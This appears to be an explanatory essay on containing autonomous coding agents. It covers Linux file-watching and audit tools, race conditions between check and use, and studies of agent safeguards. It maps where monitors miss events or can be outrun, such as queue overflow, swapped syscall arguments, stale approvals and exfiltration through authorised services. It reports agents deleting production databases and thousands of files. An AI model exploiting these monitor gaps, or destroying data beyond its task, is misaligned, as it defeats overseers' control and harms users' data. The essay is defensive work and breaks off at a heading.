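# Can after-the-fact monitoring contain an autonomous coding agent?

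## The question and the terms it needs

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, issuing commands and file edits that software carries out with little or no human approval. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. A programmer gives the agent a task, such as repairing a program that no longer compiles, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs tests until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or cost. The commands run on real computers, so an agent that misreads its task or follows instructions an outsider has planted in a file can delete data or send it to strangers.

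To contain an agent means to keep its effects within stated limits, even when the agent tries to exceed them. Some safeguards try to do this by checking each action before it runs, when they can still block it. In after-the-fact monitoring, a program observes actions after the computer has carried them out, and raises an alarm or stops the agent if something looks wrong.

Claude Code's main safeguard was originally its user, who was asked to approve every file write, shell command and network access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the requests piled up. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often mid-task. In effect, they had largely switched from checking actions beforehand to after-the-fact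 monitoring. Anthropic considers this fallible too, because the user has to be technical and attentive enough to notice that the agent has gone off track.

Agents also work for longer without a pause. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces Anthropic's measurements, in which the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. In an automated pipeline, such stretches can add up to hours in which nobody is watching. The time horizons in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measure how long a task takes a skilled person, not how long an agent runs. Anthropic has also reported that people now use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week.

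The agent has broad access during this time. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a typical set-up in which the agent can read and write files, run code and send network requests on a machine that also holds passwords and API keys (codes that programs use to identify themselves to online services).

### A running example

Suppose that a company's build is failing, which means that the automatic process that compiles and tests its program stops with an error. A developer asks an agent to repair it and leaves for a meeting. While working on the repair, the agent does three things that nobody wanted:

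- (a) It overwrites a source file that had nothing to do with the fault.
- (b) It deletes a database table, on the mistaken assumption that the table holds only test data.
- (c) It sends a credential, the key to the company's cloud account, to an outside server, because the key appears in an error log that the agent uploads to a diagnostic service.

The developer can undo the overwrite in seconds if the project's version-control system, which keeps earlier versions of each file, has a copy. The table can be restored only if a backup exists, and only to its state when the backup ran. No one can reliably take the credential back from the outside server. The company can revoke it so that it no longer works, but this does not reverse whatever the recipient has already done with it. The effects would be the same if an outsider had tricked the agent into causing them.

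### From a command to its effect

The path to the overwritten file begins with text. The harness, the software around the model, assembles a prompt from the developer's request, a list of available tools and the session history, and sends it to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in Codex the model then returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command. Nothing outside the model has changed yet. OpenAI's *Local shell*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, states that the model sends a command and the developer's code executes it.

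The harness carries out the tool call, usually by starting a process, which is a running program. Here the process is a shell, which may start other processes, such as a compiler or a script. None of these can write to the disk or the network directly. Each has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. To overwrite the source file, a process makes one system call to open the file, which often also empties it, and another to write the new contents. Once the kernel has carried out these calls, the action (what the agent asked for) has produced an effect (a change outside the model). The harness then adds the command's output to the prompt and the loop starts again. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, the period between a user's message and the agent's final reply.

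Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ActPlane* that a single tool call can run arbitrary scripts and touch many files, and that a check at the tool call covers only the request. If the agent asks to run a script it wrote earlier, the request may contain little more than the script's name, even though the script can change files or start other programs.

The table and the credential are more complicated cases because their effects happen on other computers. The agent's process connects to a database server, which deletes the table. The kernel on the agent's machine handles only a connection to a network address, and encryption usually hides the content. Joos and Pradel note that installing a software package and sending data to an attacker can look alike at that level.

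A safeguard can act at several points along this path. Before the effect, it can examine and refuse the tool call, the individual system call or the outgoing network request. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's tools to system calls and the model to an untrusted user. The comparison fits here because tool calls and system calls are both requests that other software can refuse. Operating-system designers have long called a mechanism that checks every such request a reference monitor.

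A safeguard can intervene during the effect only if the effect takes time. A command that deletes a folder with thousands of files makes at least one system call per file, so killing the process halfway saves the rest. After the effect, a safeguard can record what happened, alert someone or stop the agent.

Claude Code's settings follow the same order of events. Users can attach hooks, their own commands that run automatically at set points in a session. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists which hooks can block an action. A hook can block a tool call if it runs before the call, but not if it runs afterward, because the tool has already run. A hook that responds to a changed file cannot block the change either. A hook that runs after a batch of tool calls cannot block those calls, but it can stop the loop before the next request to the model, which prevents whatever the agent would have done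 next.

### Detecting, preventing, containing and recovering

Detecting a harmful act means recognising that it is happening or has happened, which produces information such as an alarm or a log entry. Preventing the act means ensuring that its effect never occurs. Prevention may concern a single act, while containment, as defined above, concerns limits on everything the agent might do. Recovery means restoring the state that existed before the effect.

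Detection prevents an act only if it comes before the effect and a person or program then refuses the action in time. In one experiment, Joos and Pradel gave an agent a tool that checked code patches as described but also deleted a system file holding group passwords. AgentSentinel, one of the defences they tested, uses a language model to judge events on the machine after they occur, and kills the process responsible for a harmful one. It correctly flagged the deletion and killed the process, but the file was already gone. Joos and Pradel's own system, AgentBouncer, has the kernel hold a system call until a decision arrives. It refused the deletion, and the agent finished its task. Because Joos and Pradel were comparing their own system with others, their overall scores call for some caution. This result, however, depends only on the order of events, and any monitor that judges a deletion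 only after it happens would also lose the file.

A safeguard that acts before harm occurs can still fail. Of the 340 attacks in the same study, 10.59% succeeded against AgentBouncer. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a model, rather than the user, approves or blocks commands, and Anthropic estimates that it catches roughly 83% of overeager actions before they execute. Both systems prevent many harmful actions, but neither limits what the agent can do when the system misjudges an action.

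Anthropic therefore distinguishes supervising what an agent does from restricting what it can do. Restriction usually involves a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and networks the code inside it can reach. If the cloud key in the running example had never entered the sandbox, the agent could not have sent it anywhere, whether or not any program detected the attempt. But a sandbox must give the agent enough access to do its job, so an agent allowed to edit source files could still ruin them. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), a study of how agents run code, makes this point about isolation in general and recommends monitoring as a complement.

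### Three readings of the question

Whether after-the-fact monitoring can contain a coding agent depends on how much harm is allowed. The strictest limit allows none, so the safeguard has to stop the first harmful act. A monitor that reacts to harmful effects cannot do this, because the first effect has already occurred by the time it reacts. However, a harmless step often comes before the harm, and a monitor that reacts to that step might stop the agent in time. In the running example, the agent has to read the log containing the credential before it can send the credential. A monitor that detects the read would have to stop the agent before it sends the credential, which can happen a small fraction of a second later if a single script does both.

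A more modest aim is to limit the total damage. What matters then is the exposure time, the time from the first harmful act until the agent can no longer act. If harm builds up at a steady rate *r* over an exposure time *T*, the damage is

*D* = *r* × *T*,

and halving the exposure time halves the damage. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports an alleged case of this kind, in which a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that average pace, a stop after ten seconds would have saved about 43,000 of them. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* has this aim in mind when it recommends monitoring that ends unsafe behaviour, such as excessive use of computing resources, before the impact escalates.

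The formula does not apply when a single act does all the harm. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records such a case at a company that runs a rental-management platform. One request to the company's hosting provider, Railway, started the deletion. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which is Railway's own account, reports that the deletion ran immediately. An alarm after that request could not have reduced the damage.

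Containment can also mean only that the earlier state can be restored, which depends more on preparation than on speed. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as its live data, so one deletion put both out of the company's reach. Railway nevertheless recovered the database, and it now holds all such deletions for 48 hours, during which the customer can undo them. An alarm that arrives a day late therefore still leaves time to act. The monitor tells people that there is something to restore, but restoring it depends on a backup or delay that somebody has to set up before the agent starts work.

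For the running example, the three readings call for different measures:

| Act | Stop the first harmful act | Limit the total damage | Restore the earlier state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Overwriting a source file | Refuse the write | Stop the agent before it overwrites more files | Fetch the old version from version control |
| (b) Deleting a database table | Refuse the command before it reaches the database | Stop the agent before it deletes more tables | Restore a backup, if one exists |
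| (c) Sending out a credential | Keep the credential out of the agent's reach, or refuse the request | Revoke the credential and stop the agent | Not possible |

Revoking a leaked credential works only if someone learns of the leak, which may be harder to detect than a missing file or table. Anthropic warns that when a manipulated agent sends data out through a service it has permission to use, the log contains only a successful, authorised request, so a monitor that reads the log afterwards finds no sign of harm.

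## What file watchers such as inotify and fanotify report, and what they miss

A reactive watcher (a program that does after-the-fact monitoring) can react only to events that reach it. On Linux, it can get events from several parts of the kernel. Two of these, inotify and fanotify, report file activity. Audit logs and tracing tools also cover other system calls, such as those that start programs or open network connections.

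### How inotify works

Many developer tools use inotify, for example to recompile a program whenever someone saves a source file. The Linux man-pages' *inotify(7)*, the manual page for these system calls, describes a process with three main steps:

1. The watcher asks the kernel for an inotify instance, which comes with a queue for events. It then adds a watch for each file or directory and lists the kinds of event it wants, such as openings, modifications or deletions.
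2. When any program does one of these things, the kernel carries out the operation and adds an event to the queue. The program continues without waiting for the watcher.
3. The watcher reads the events from the queue. If the queue is empty, the watcher normally waits until an event arrives.

Each event contains a number that identifies the watch, a code for the kind of activity and, if the watch is on a directory, the name of the affected file. It does not contain the file's old or new contents.

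In the running example, suppose a watcher monitors the directory that holds the source files. When the agent overwrites a file there, the kernel queues events for the open, the write and the close. The watcher receives the write event only after the new contents are in place. Opening the file may have erased the old contents even earlier.

In a message proposing additions to the inotify manual page, Michael (2014) described "a very big gap" between knowing what the inotify calls do and using them to monitor files reliably. The page now lists many limitations.

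### Events that inotify loses or never produces

By default, the kernel stores up to 16,384 unread events per inotify instance, a limit that an administrator can change. Once the queue is full, the kernel drops further events and adds a special event to mark the overflow. This event indicates that the watcher has missed something, but not what. The Linux man-pages suggest rebuilding the watcher's record of the files, which may mean starting again with a new inotify instance.

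How soon the queue fills depends on how fast the agent generates events and how fast the watcher reads them. In the alleged case that Fadilpašić reported, an agent deleted about 480 files a second. At one event per deletion, the queue would have taken about 34 seconds to overflow if the watcher had stopped reading. But a script can work much faster, and an ordinary build also opens, writes and closes many files. At 100,000 events a second, the queue would fill in about a sixth of a second. A watcher that uses a language model to judge each event therefore needs to move the events into its own memory first.

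The kernel also merges an event with the previous one if the two are identical and the watcher has not yet read the earlier one. Ten writes to the same file may therefore appear as one event, so an alarm that goes off after a certain number of writes could undercount them. Deletions of differently named files stay separate.

A watch on a directory does not cover its subdirectories. The watcher has to add a watch for each one, which can take a long time in a large project. A new subdirectory may already contain files by the time the watcher adds a watch, so the Linux man-pages recommend scanning it immediately after adding the watch. The scan shows the subdirectory's contents at that moment, but not the changes that led to them.

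Linux also limits the number of inotify watches. The limit applies to each user rather than each application, according to *Linux inotify limits* in the documentation for Watchexec, a tool that reruns commands when files change. A watcher that runs under the developer's account therefore shares its allowance with the developer's code editor and any other tools that watch files.

For monitoring an agent, inotify's most serious omission is probably that it does not identify the process or user behind an event. The developer's editor, the compiler and the agent may all write to the same directory, and their events look alike. A watcher could raise an alarm about an overwritten source file, but it would need another source of information to determine which process to kill. It also cannot easily distinguish its own file operations from those of other programs.

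The Linux man-pages list other gaps:

- Inotify does not report changes that a program makes by mapping a file into memory and then writing to that memory.
- It does not report changes that other computers make on a network filesystem. If the agent works on a shared folder from another computer, a watcher on the developer's machine has to check the folder at regular intervals instead.
- It cannot monitor certain special filesystems, such as /proc, through which the kernel presents information about running processes.
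- It identifies files by name, and a file may have a new name, or no longer exist, by the time the watcher reads the event.

When a program renames a file, the kernel produces one event for the old name and one for the new name, linked by a shared number. Other events can come between the two, and the second may never arrive if the file has moved to a directory without a watch. A watcher that processes only the first event may report the move as a deletion.

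Software bugs can also cause inotify and fanotify to miss events. The change log for the Linux kernel's notification code, *kernel/linux.git/fs/notify, branch v7.3-rc1* (2026), includes an August 2026 fix for a timing bug that affected both. When two programs changed their watches on the same file at the same moment, one of them could stop receiving reports of writes to that file. The bug was present in an unmodified copy of Linux 6.12.95.

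### What fanotify adds

Fanotify is a newer set of system calls, intended for uses such as virus scanning. According to the Linux man-pages' *fanotify(7)*, each event normally includes the ID of the process that caused it. A watcher can use the ID to check whether the process belongs to the agent, and stop the agent without stopping the developer's editor.

Many of an agent's commands run so briefly that the process has ended before the watcher reads the event. The process ID alone is then of limited use, because the kernel can later give the same number to another process. Fanotify can also provide a reference that always points to the same process, but it previously did not provide one after the process had ended and the system had cleaned it up. According to the Linux kernel log, developers removed this restriction in June 2026, for Linux 7.2. The change makes it easier to work out afterwards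 which process did what, but the watcher still has to find a running process to stop the agent.

Fanotify can also cover more files at once. A watcher can mark a whole filesystem, or a mount, which is a filesystem attached at one place in the directory tree, instead of adding a watch for every directory. The mark then covers new subdirectories from the start, without the gap that occurs in inotify. According to the Linux man-pages' *fanotify_mark(2)*, a mark on a filesystem can report creations, deletions and renames, but a mark on a mount cannot. A watcher meant to detect deletions throughout a project would therefore need the filesystem mark.

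Most of these additions require administrator rights. Since Linux 5.13, ordinary users have been able to run a restricted version of fanotify. According to the Linux man page *fanotify_init(2)*, they cannot mark a mount or a filesystem, and they do not receive the IDs of other processes. Fanotify therefore offers them little more than inotify does.

Fanotify shares several of inotify's limits. It does not report memory-mapped changes or changes that other computers make on a network filesystem. It may merge consecutive events if they concern the same file and come from the same process. It can also lose events when its queue overflows. Before Linux 5.13, the queue limit was fixed at 16,384 events, the same as inotify's default, but administrators can now adjust it. A watcher with administrator rights can request an unlimited queue, but then a backlog uses up memory instead of causing lost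 events.

### Permission events

The events described so far are notifications, which need no answer. Fanotify also has permission events. When a process tries to open a file that a watcher has marked for these events, the kernel puts the request in the watcher's queue and makes the process wait. The watcher reads the request and writes back an answer that allows or denies it. If the watcher denies the request, the open fails with an error.

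With permission events, a watcher becomes a partial interceptor. They cover four kinds of operation:

- opening a file or directory
- reading a file or directory
- opening a file in order to run it as a program
- since Linux 6.14, accessing part of a file's contents, which includes writing to it.

Goldstein's *fsnotify* describes the last of these as a way to fill in a file's contents before a program uses them. A storage manager might keep rarely used files on slower equipment and fetch them only when a program asks for them. Unlike the older read event, the new event also comes before a program modifies a file with certain system calls, including the ordinary write call. A watcher can deny the request and so stop a write before the contents change.

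Permission events do not cover creating, deleting or renaming a file, or changing its owner or access rights, so fanotify can report these operations only after they happen. When a tool deleted the group password file in an experiment by Joos and Pradel, a fanotify watcher could have reported the deletion but not blocked it.

Kernel developers have discussed filling some of these gaps. A 2022 patch discussion, *fsnotify*, concerned a permission check for deleting files and directories. Goldstein (2025), in *fanotify*, proposed a separate event before writes, so that a watcher could subscribe to writes alone. The Linux man-pages list neither as a permission event. The Linux kernel log from late May to early August 2026, up to the first test version of Linux 7.3, shows fixes and better process identification but no new permission events.

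A permission event for opening a file gives the watcher the process ID and access to the file, but doesn't show whether the process intends to read or write. Refusing every request to open the unrelated source file would prevent the overwrite, but it would also stop the agent from reading the file, which may be necessary to find the fault. The event added in Linux 6.14 has a similar drawback because it comes before both reads and writes. Permission events are therefore better suited to files that the agent has no reason to open, such as one that stores a password.

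They could also help with the credential in the error log. A virus scanner can examine a file before letting another program open it, and a watcher could likewise search the log for keys. If it found one, it could block the agent's process from opening the log. The agent would then have to work without the log, or the developer would have to provide a copy with the key removed.

#### Delays and failures

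According to the Linux man-pages, when a watcher closes its connection to fanotify, which also happens if it crashes, the kernel allows all requests still waiting for an answer. Later requests no longer go to that watcher. This keeps a faulty virus scanner from freezing the computer, but it is the wrong default for containing an agent, because losing the watcher removes the restriction.

A watcher that keeps running but does not answer causes the opposite problem. The Linux kernel note *fanotify*, on a change made for Linux 6.18, reports that antivirus programs have repeatedly locked up this way. While handling one permission event, the program indirectly triggers another, which it cannot answer because it is still busy with the first. The kernel can now print a warning when a watcher has read a permission event but not answered it within a set time. This helps people find the cause, but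 the event remains unanswered.

Every answer also takes time. If a build opens 10,000 files one after another and the watcher needs a millisecond to answer for each, the build takes ten seconds longer. If a language model needs a second for each, the delay is nearly three hours. Watchers can reduce the number of requests by telling fanotify to ignore certain files or directories, and can answer most of the rest with simple rules. Even a quick, correct answer may not be enough if the file changes between the check and its use, which is a race condition.

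### Audit logs and eBPF tracing

The Linux audit system records system calls that match rules set by an administrator. A typical record includes the call, some of its arguments, whether it succeeded, and the process, user and program responsible. Rules can cover starting a program, deleting a file or connecting to a network address. They can also distinguish opening a file for reading from opening it for writing, which a fanotify permission event does not.

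This would give the developer a much better account of the failed build repair. The log could show that the agent's shell started a script, that the script opened the source file for writing, and that another process then connected to an outside server. However, the kernel completes the record as the system call ends, so a program reading the log can respond only after the call. The audit system can also run out of room for unread records. Administrators can set the machine to halt when this happens, which keeps the log complete but stops all other work.

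According to the Linux man-pages, a fanotify watcher with the necessary rights can mark its answer to a request so that the audit system logs it. An investigator could then see which requests the watcher allowed or denied, as well as what the agent did.

eBPF is a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, where they run each time the kernel reaches a chosen point. A tracing tool might attach one to the start of a system call to record its arguments, and another to the end to record the result. It can follow the agent's processes and everything they start, and can discard irrelevant events inside the kernel instead of passing them all on.

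A tracing program that runs at the start of a system call may record a deletion before the file disappears. It usually passes the record through a buffer to an ordinary program outside the kernel, which decides how to respond while the system call continues. If the buffer fills up, the tool loses events. The tracing program can respond faster by sending a signal from inside the kernel to kill the process, but the operation in progress may still finish. eBPF programs can also attach to the kernel's security checks and refuse an operation there. The time needed to read a buffer then doesn't matter, because the program is intercepting actions.

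Kernel developers continue to extend what such tools can record. *Leading items* (LWN.net Weekly Edition, 24 April 2025) introduces a discussion about adding tracing points to the kernel layer that handles requests to all filesystems, and covers a proposal to let ordinary programs recognise and log filesystem changes before they happen. The Linux kernel log shows that Linux 7.2 added a tracing point to the function that produces file notifications.

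Audit logs and system-call tracing normally don't show what an encrypted connection carries. Some eBPF tools also attach to a program's encryption library, where they can record data before it is encrypted. Such a tool might record a command to delete a database table or a credential in an upload. However, it has to support the particular library, and someone has to decide whether the monitor may collect passwords and customer data.

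### The three acts compared

The following table assumes that the watchers run on the agent's machine with administrator rights, and that the database is on another computer.

| Tool | (a) Overwriting a source file | (b) Deleting a database table | (c) Sending out a credential | Response arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inotify | Reports the change, but not the process | Nothing | At most, reports that some process read the log file | After the operation |
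| fanotify notifications | Report the change and the process | Nothing | At most, report which process read the log file | After the operation |
| fanotify permission events | Can refuse access to the file | Nothing | Can refuse access to the log file, but cannot stop the sending | Before the operation |
| Audit log | Records the process and the system call | Records the connection to the database server | Records the connection to the outside server | After the operation |
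| eBPF tracing | Records the process and the system call | Records the connection, and the command if the tool can read it before encryption | Records the connection, and the contents on the same condition | Usually after the operation |

Even with every listed tool running, the developer could not rely on them to save the database table. The file watchers receive no event on the agent's machine, and a connection record looks the same whether the agent reads the table or deletes it. A tool that can read the command would detect the deletion, but the command might reach the database server before anyone could respond. A log on the database server would be a better record of what happened, but it would not prevent the deletion.

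For the credential, the most useful event is the earlier one, when the agent's process opens the error log. An agent repairing a build has good reason to read an error log, so a notification that it did so would hardly justify an alarm. A permission event is more useful because the watcher can search the log for the key before the agent's process gets the contents.

### Watchers as a record for undo

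A watcher that responds too late to prevent a change can still make it easier to reverse. It could copy the project before the agent starts, then save a new version of a file each time a process finishes writing to it. When the agent overwrites a file, the watcher already has the previous version. This is especially helpful for work the developer has not yet committed to version control.

The watcher has to make its copies in advance, since an event contains no file contents and a deleted file may no longer be there to copy. It may also miss a version if two writes follow each other quickly. After a queue overflow, it would need to compare the project with its latest copies to find what had changed. The Linux man-pages recommend such consistency checks for any program that tracks files with inotify.

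With permission events, the watcher can pause the process's request, copy the file, and then allow the request. It does not need to determine whether the agent's action is harmful. The process IDs that fanotify reports would help the developer undo the agent's changes while keeping changes made by hand in the same period.

The copies also need to be somewhere the agent cannot change. If the watcher kept them in the project directory, a single command could delete both the files and the copies, much as happened at PocketOS.

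## Race conditions between checking an action and carrying it out

A safeguard that checks every action in advance can still let a harmful one through, because what it checked may change before the computer uses it. Programmers call this flaw TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use"). It is a type of race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

Suppose a developer's project contains `logs/latest`, a symbolic link (a small file that only points to another file) to Monday's error log. The agent asks to read `logs/latest`. A safeguard follows the link, searches Monday's log for passwords and keys, finds none and approves the request. Before the agent opens the file, a routine job starts a new log for Tuesday and points the link at it. The agent then opens `logs/latest` and gets Tuesday's log, which contains the company's cloud key. This can happen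 without anyone planning it, even when the safeguard is right about the file it examined.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the flaw for agents that use web browsers, but their definition also fits files. Let *s*₁ be the state of the environment when the check takes place and *s*₂ its state when the action takes place. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the item or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The flaw occurs if

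*s*₁ ≠ *s*₂ and Bind(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₂).

In the example, *a* is "read `logs/latest`", which refers to Monday's log in *s*₁ and Tuesday's in *s*₂. A change elsewhere in the project would not matter. A designer can therefore either stop the state from changing between the check and the execution or make sure the action keeps referring to the same thing.

### Early checks and late reports

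A reactive watcher has a different timing problem, because files may change while the events describing them wait in a queue. Suppose the agent overwrites a settings file, and then a build script replaces that file with a fresh copy. If the watcher only then processes the agent's write, it will open the fresh copy and may report no problem.

If a check runs too early, a better-designed one could still prevent the effect, which has not happened yet. Speeding up a monitor that reports after the effect would only make its record more accurate.

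Late reports can also lead a monitor to stop harmless work. AgentSentinel checks events after they occur. Joos and Pradel examined its false alarms in runs without an attack. Of 36 harmless tool calls it blocked, it had checked 29 against outdated information about the agent's tool call.

### Why a separate checking process is fragile

To open a file, a program normally passes the kernel the address in the program's memory where the file's name is stored. A separate process that checks the request has to read the name from that address. If the process approves the request, the kernel then reads the name from the same address. Between the two reads, another thread (a part of the same program that runs at the same time and shares its memory) can change the name, causing the kernel to open a different file from the one that was approved.

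Linux has a feature called seccomp, which filters the system calls that a process may make. One of its options, user notification, passes a call to a separate process known as the supervisor:

1. The process makes a system call that the filter selects. The kernel pauses the calling thread and notifies the supervisor.
2. The supervisor receives the type of call and its arguments. It can also read the process's memory to find, for example, a file name.
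3. The supervisor either sends back a result, in which case the kernel does not carry out the call, or tells the kernel to continue with the call as usual.

Seccomp user notification is a poor place to check a coding agent's actions, because an attacker could change a system call's arguments while the call waits for the supervisor's answer. The Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* states that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions". The supervisor should tell the kernel to continue only when the kernel or another security mechanism would block the call if its arguments became unsafe. The feature is meant to let a supervisor with more rights do something on behalf of a program with fewer, such as attaching a filesystem.

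The paused call may also end early if the process receives a signal. The program may then reuse the memory that held the file name. The Linux man-pages therefore require the supervisor to check, after each read from that memory and before using the data, that the call is still waiting.

In 2003 and 2007, security researchers described these races in system-call interposition tools, which check calls on their way to the kernel. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says the races are common in such tools.

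AgentBouncer also uses seccomp to pass system calls to a separate process. When no earlier decision or fixed rule applies, that process consults a language model, which takes 3.3 seconds on average. If the process then told the kernel to continue the call, a file name could have changed during those seconds. The process could avoid this race by opening the file itself. The manual's warning applies to any tool with this structure, however accurate its model is.

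### Remedies in the operating system

#### Resolving a name once

When the kernel opens a file, it gives the program a file descriptor, a number that stands for that open file. The descriptor keeps referring to the same file even if someone renames the file or changes a link that led to it. A safeguard can therefore open the file, examine it through the descriptor and give the agent's process that same descriptor. In the example, the agent would get Monday's log even if `logs/latest` pointed elsewhere by then.

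Checking a file by name and then opening it by name is an old mistake. A program can use the Unix system call `access` to check whether a user may open a file. The Linux man-pages advise against using it for this purpose, because the user might exploit the short interval between the check and the opening of the file.

A newer system call, `openat2`, checks the path and opens the file in one operation. According to the Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*, a program can require that the path contain no symbolic links or that it never leave a given directory. If the kernel cannot rule out that a simultaneous change has led the path outside that directory, the call fails and the program can try again. Linux kernel documentation gives protection against changing paths as a reason for these restrictions. Refusing every symbolic link is often impractical because ordinary projects contain many of them.

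Anthropic has a related rule for Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, which can reach only the folders that the user selects. The software must resolve symbolic links before it validates a path. Otherwise, a path through a link in a permitted folder could pass the check and lead to a file outside that folder. This order matters even if nothing changes between the check and the use. If something might change, the software must also open the file it validated rather than look up the original path again.

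A descriptor fixes which file the agent gets, but not what the file contains. Another process could add a key to Monday's log after the safeguard has searched it. Fanotify's permission events have the same limit. The kernel finds the file before it requests the watcher's approval, so changing a link after that has no effect, but the contents can still change after the watcher approves. To prevent this, the safeguard would have to give the agent a private copy of the contents it searched.

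#### Copying the arguments

The checker can also copy a call's arguments into its own memory before it decides. Linux kernel documentation recommends this, and it ensures the checker bases its whole decision on the same values. But if the checker then lets the kernel continue the call, the kernel still reads the arguments from the agent's process, where they may have changed.

The copy is therefore most useful if the supervisor also makes the call itself. For example, the supervisor can open a file using its own copy of the name, then place the resulting descriptor in the agent's process. Linux has supported this since version 5.9, and since version 5.14 the supervisor can place the descriptor and answer the waiting call in a single step.

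This makes the supervisor more complicated, because it has to reproduce what the kernel would have done for the agent's process, including resolving paths relative to that process's current directory. The supervisor also often has more rights than the agent, so a mistake in it could do more damage than the agent could have done alone.

#### Checking inside the kernel

An ordinary seccomp filter runs in the kernel and avoids the race because it checks only the numbers that the program passes directly. It cannot read a file name stored at an address the program passes, so it could block all deletions but not the deletion of one particular file.

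Linux security modules, which are parts of the kernel that enforce access rules, can make finer distinctions. They check many operations after the kernel has worked out which file a name refers to, so the operation goes ahead on the file they checked. But their rules have to be fast and fairly simple, so a language model that takes seconds to evaluate a request has to run outside the kernel.

The two kinds of check can work together. The kernel could enforce fixed limits, such as no writes outside the project, while a slower process judges individual requests within those limits. If an argument changes after the slower check, the kernel still enforces the fixed limits. This arrangement meets the condition in the seccomp manual, but a race could still change which file inside the project a request affects.

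#### Freezing the state

The length of the gap between checking an action and carrying it out doesn't matter if nothing can change during it. The safeguard therefore has to freeze everything that could affect the action. Pausing only the agent's calling thread is not enough, because other threads and programs continue to run.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a command before checking it. The system takes a snapshot of the agent's container (an isolated environment with its own files), runs the command there without network access, and judges the effects. It then keeps the resulting state or restores the snapshot. Because the command runs only once, the effects that pass the check are the ones that remain.

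### Approvals that go out of date

The same gap exists at the agent level, where it can last much longer. A user may approve a tool once and rely on it for months.

Anthropic distinguishes between local and remote tools. A user can inspect a tool installed on their own computer and pin its version so that it stays the same. A tool that runs on another company's server can change at any time after the user approves it. Anthropic continually reviews the tools in its own directory and recommends trying any others on made-up data first. A system-call check on the developer's machine would not detect a change on the remote server, because the tool would still connect to the same address as before.

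Project settings can cause a similar problem. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings and ran a command in them before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic changed Claude Code to read such settings and run their commands only after the user accepts. This fixes the problem at the start of a session, but a colleague may later add settings that the user had not seen when they trusted the folder.

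#### Tying an approval to what runs

In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill found that four of the eight agent runtimes they could assess on this point can run something different from what the user approved. They propose a gateway that executes only the stored, approved call. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes another method, for agents that make payments through a browser. The software records the recipient and amount that the user approved, compares them with the request as it leaves the browser, and cancels the action if they differ.

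For coding agents, an approval would ideally cover the script's exact contents. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) lists a design that issues a single-use approval for the exact bytes that will run. It also cites work on approvals that cover only the first command, not what it triggers. Suppose a developer approves a build script that calls a second script, and the agent then edits the second script. The approved file is unchanged, but running it has a different effect.

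Checking each effect as it occurs gives some protection against these race conditions. AgentBouncer reuses its model's decisions for the rest of a run, so a script that changes after approval can run again without a new decision. Joos and Pradel point out that the changed script would still need further system calls to do harm, and that AgentBouncer checks these too. Reused decisions wrongly allowed access in 2 of their 340 attacks. At least one of these failures happened because an approval covered too large a directory, not because something changed after the approval.

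### Measuring the gap in agents

Research on this problem in agents is recent. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, placed only two papers in its TOCTOU category, one on agents that call tools and the other on agents that use browsers.

#### TOCTOU-Bench

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench, the first benchmark for these flaws. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test environment with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools. They removed tasks that were designed to test planted instructions or needed fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They then examined the correct sequence of tool calls for each task by hand, and labelled 56 tasks as potentially vulnerable because one call read something and a later call relied on it being unchanged.

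The figure measures how often such a gap exists, not how often something goes wrong during it. The tasks are office work rather than programming, but coding agents often read a file and edit it several steps later, which creates a similar gap.

Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences, using GPT-4o as the main model:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage plans with a gap. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
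- **Monitoring the sequence of tool calls.** GPT-4o labelled risky pairs of tools in advance, and a monitor was to halt the agent when it was about to complete such a pair. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the correct sequences, but only 14% in the sequences the agent actually planned.
- **Fusing two tools into one**, so that the model does not have to think between the check and the use. In the messaging environment, the average gap fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

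With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is surprisingly low, given that 55 of 66 plans were vulnerable. It probably counts only the vulnerabilities the monitor detected, since detecting 14% of the 55 would give about 8 tasks, or 12% of 66. The improvement would then be about three tasks, too few to be strong evidence that the defences work.

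Fusing tools is more promising, because most of the gap is the time that the model spends thinking. The data can still change in the remaining 0.07 seconds, unless the system that holds it performs the check and the action as one atomic (indivisible) operation. Databases can often do this. In the running example, the agent could ask the database to delete the table only if it contains no customer records, with a lock that prevents anyone from adding records in the meantime. The deletion would then fail if the table contained customer records, even if the agent had looked earlier and wrongly concluded that there were none.

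#### Web pages that change

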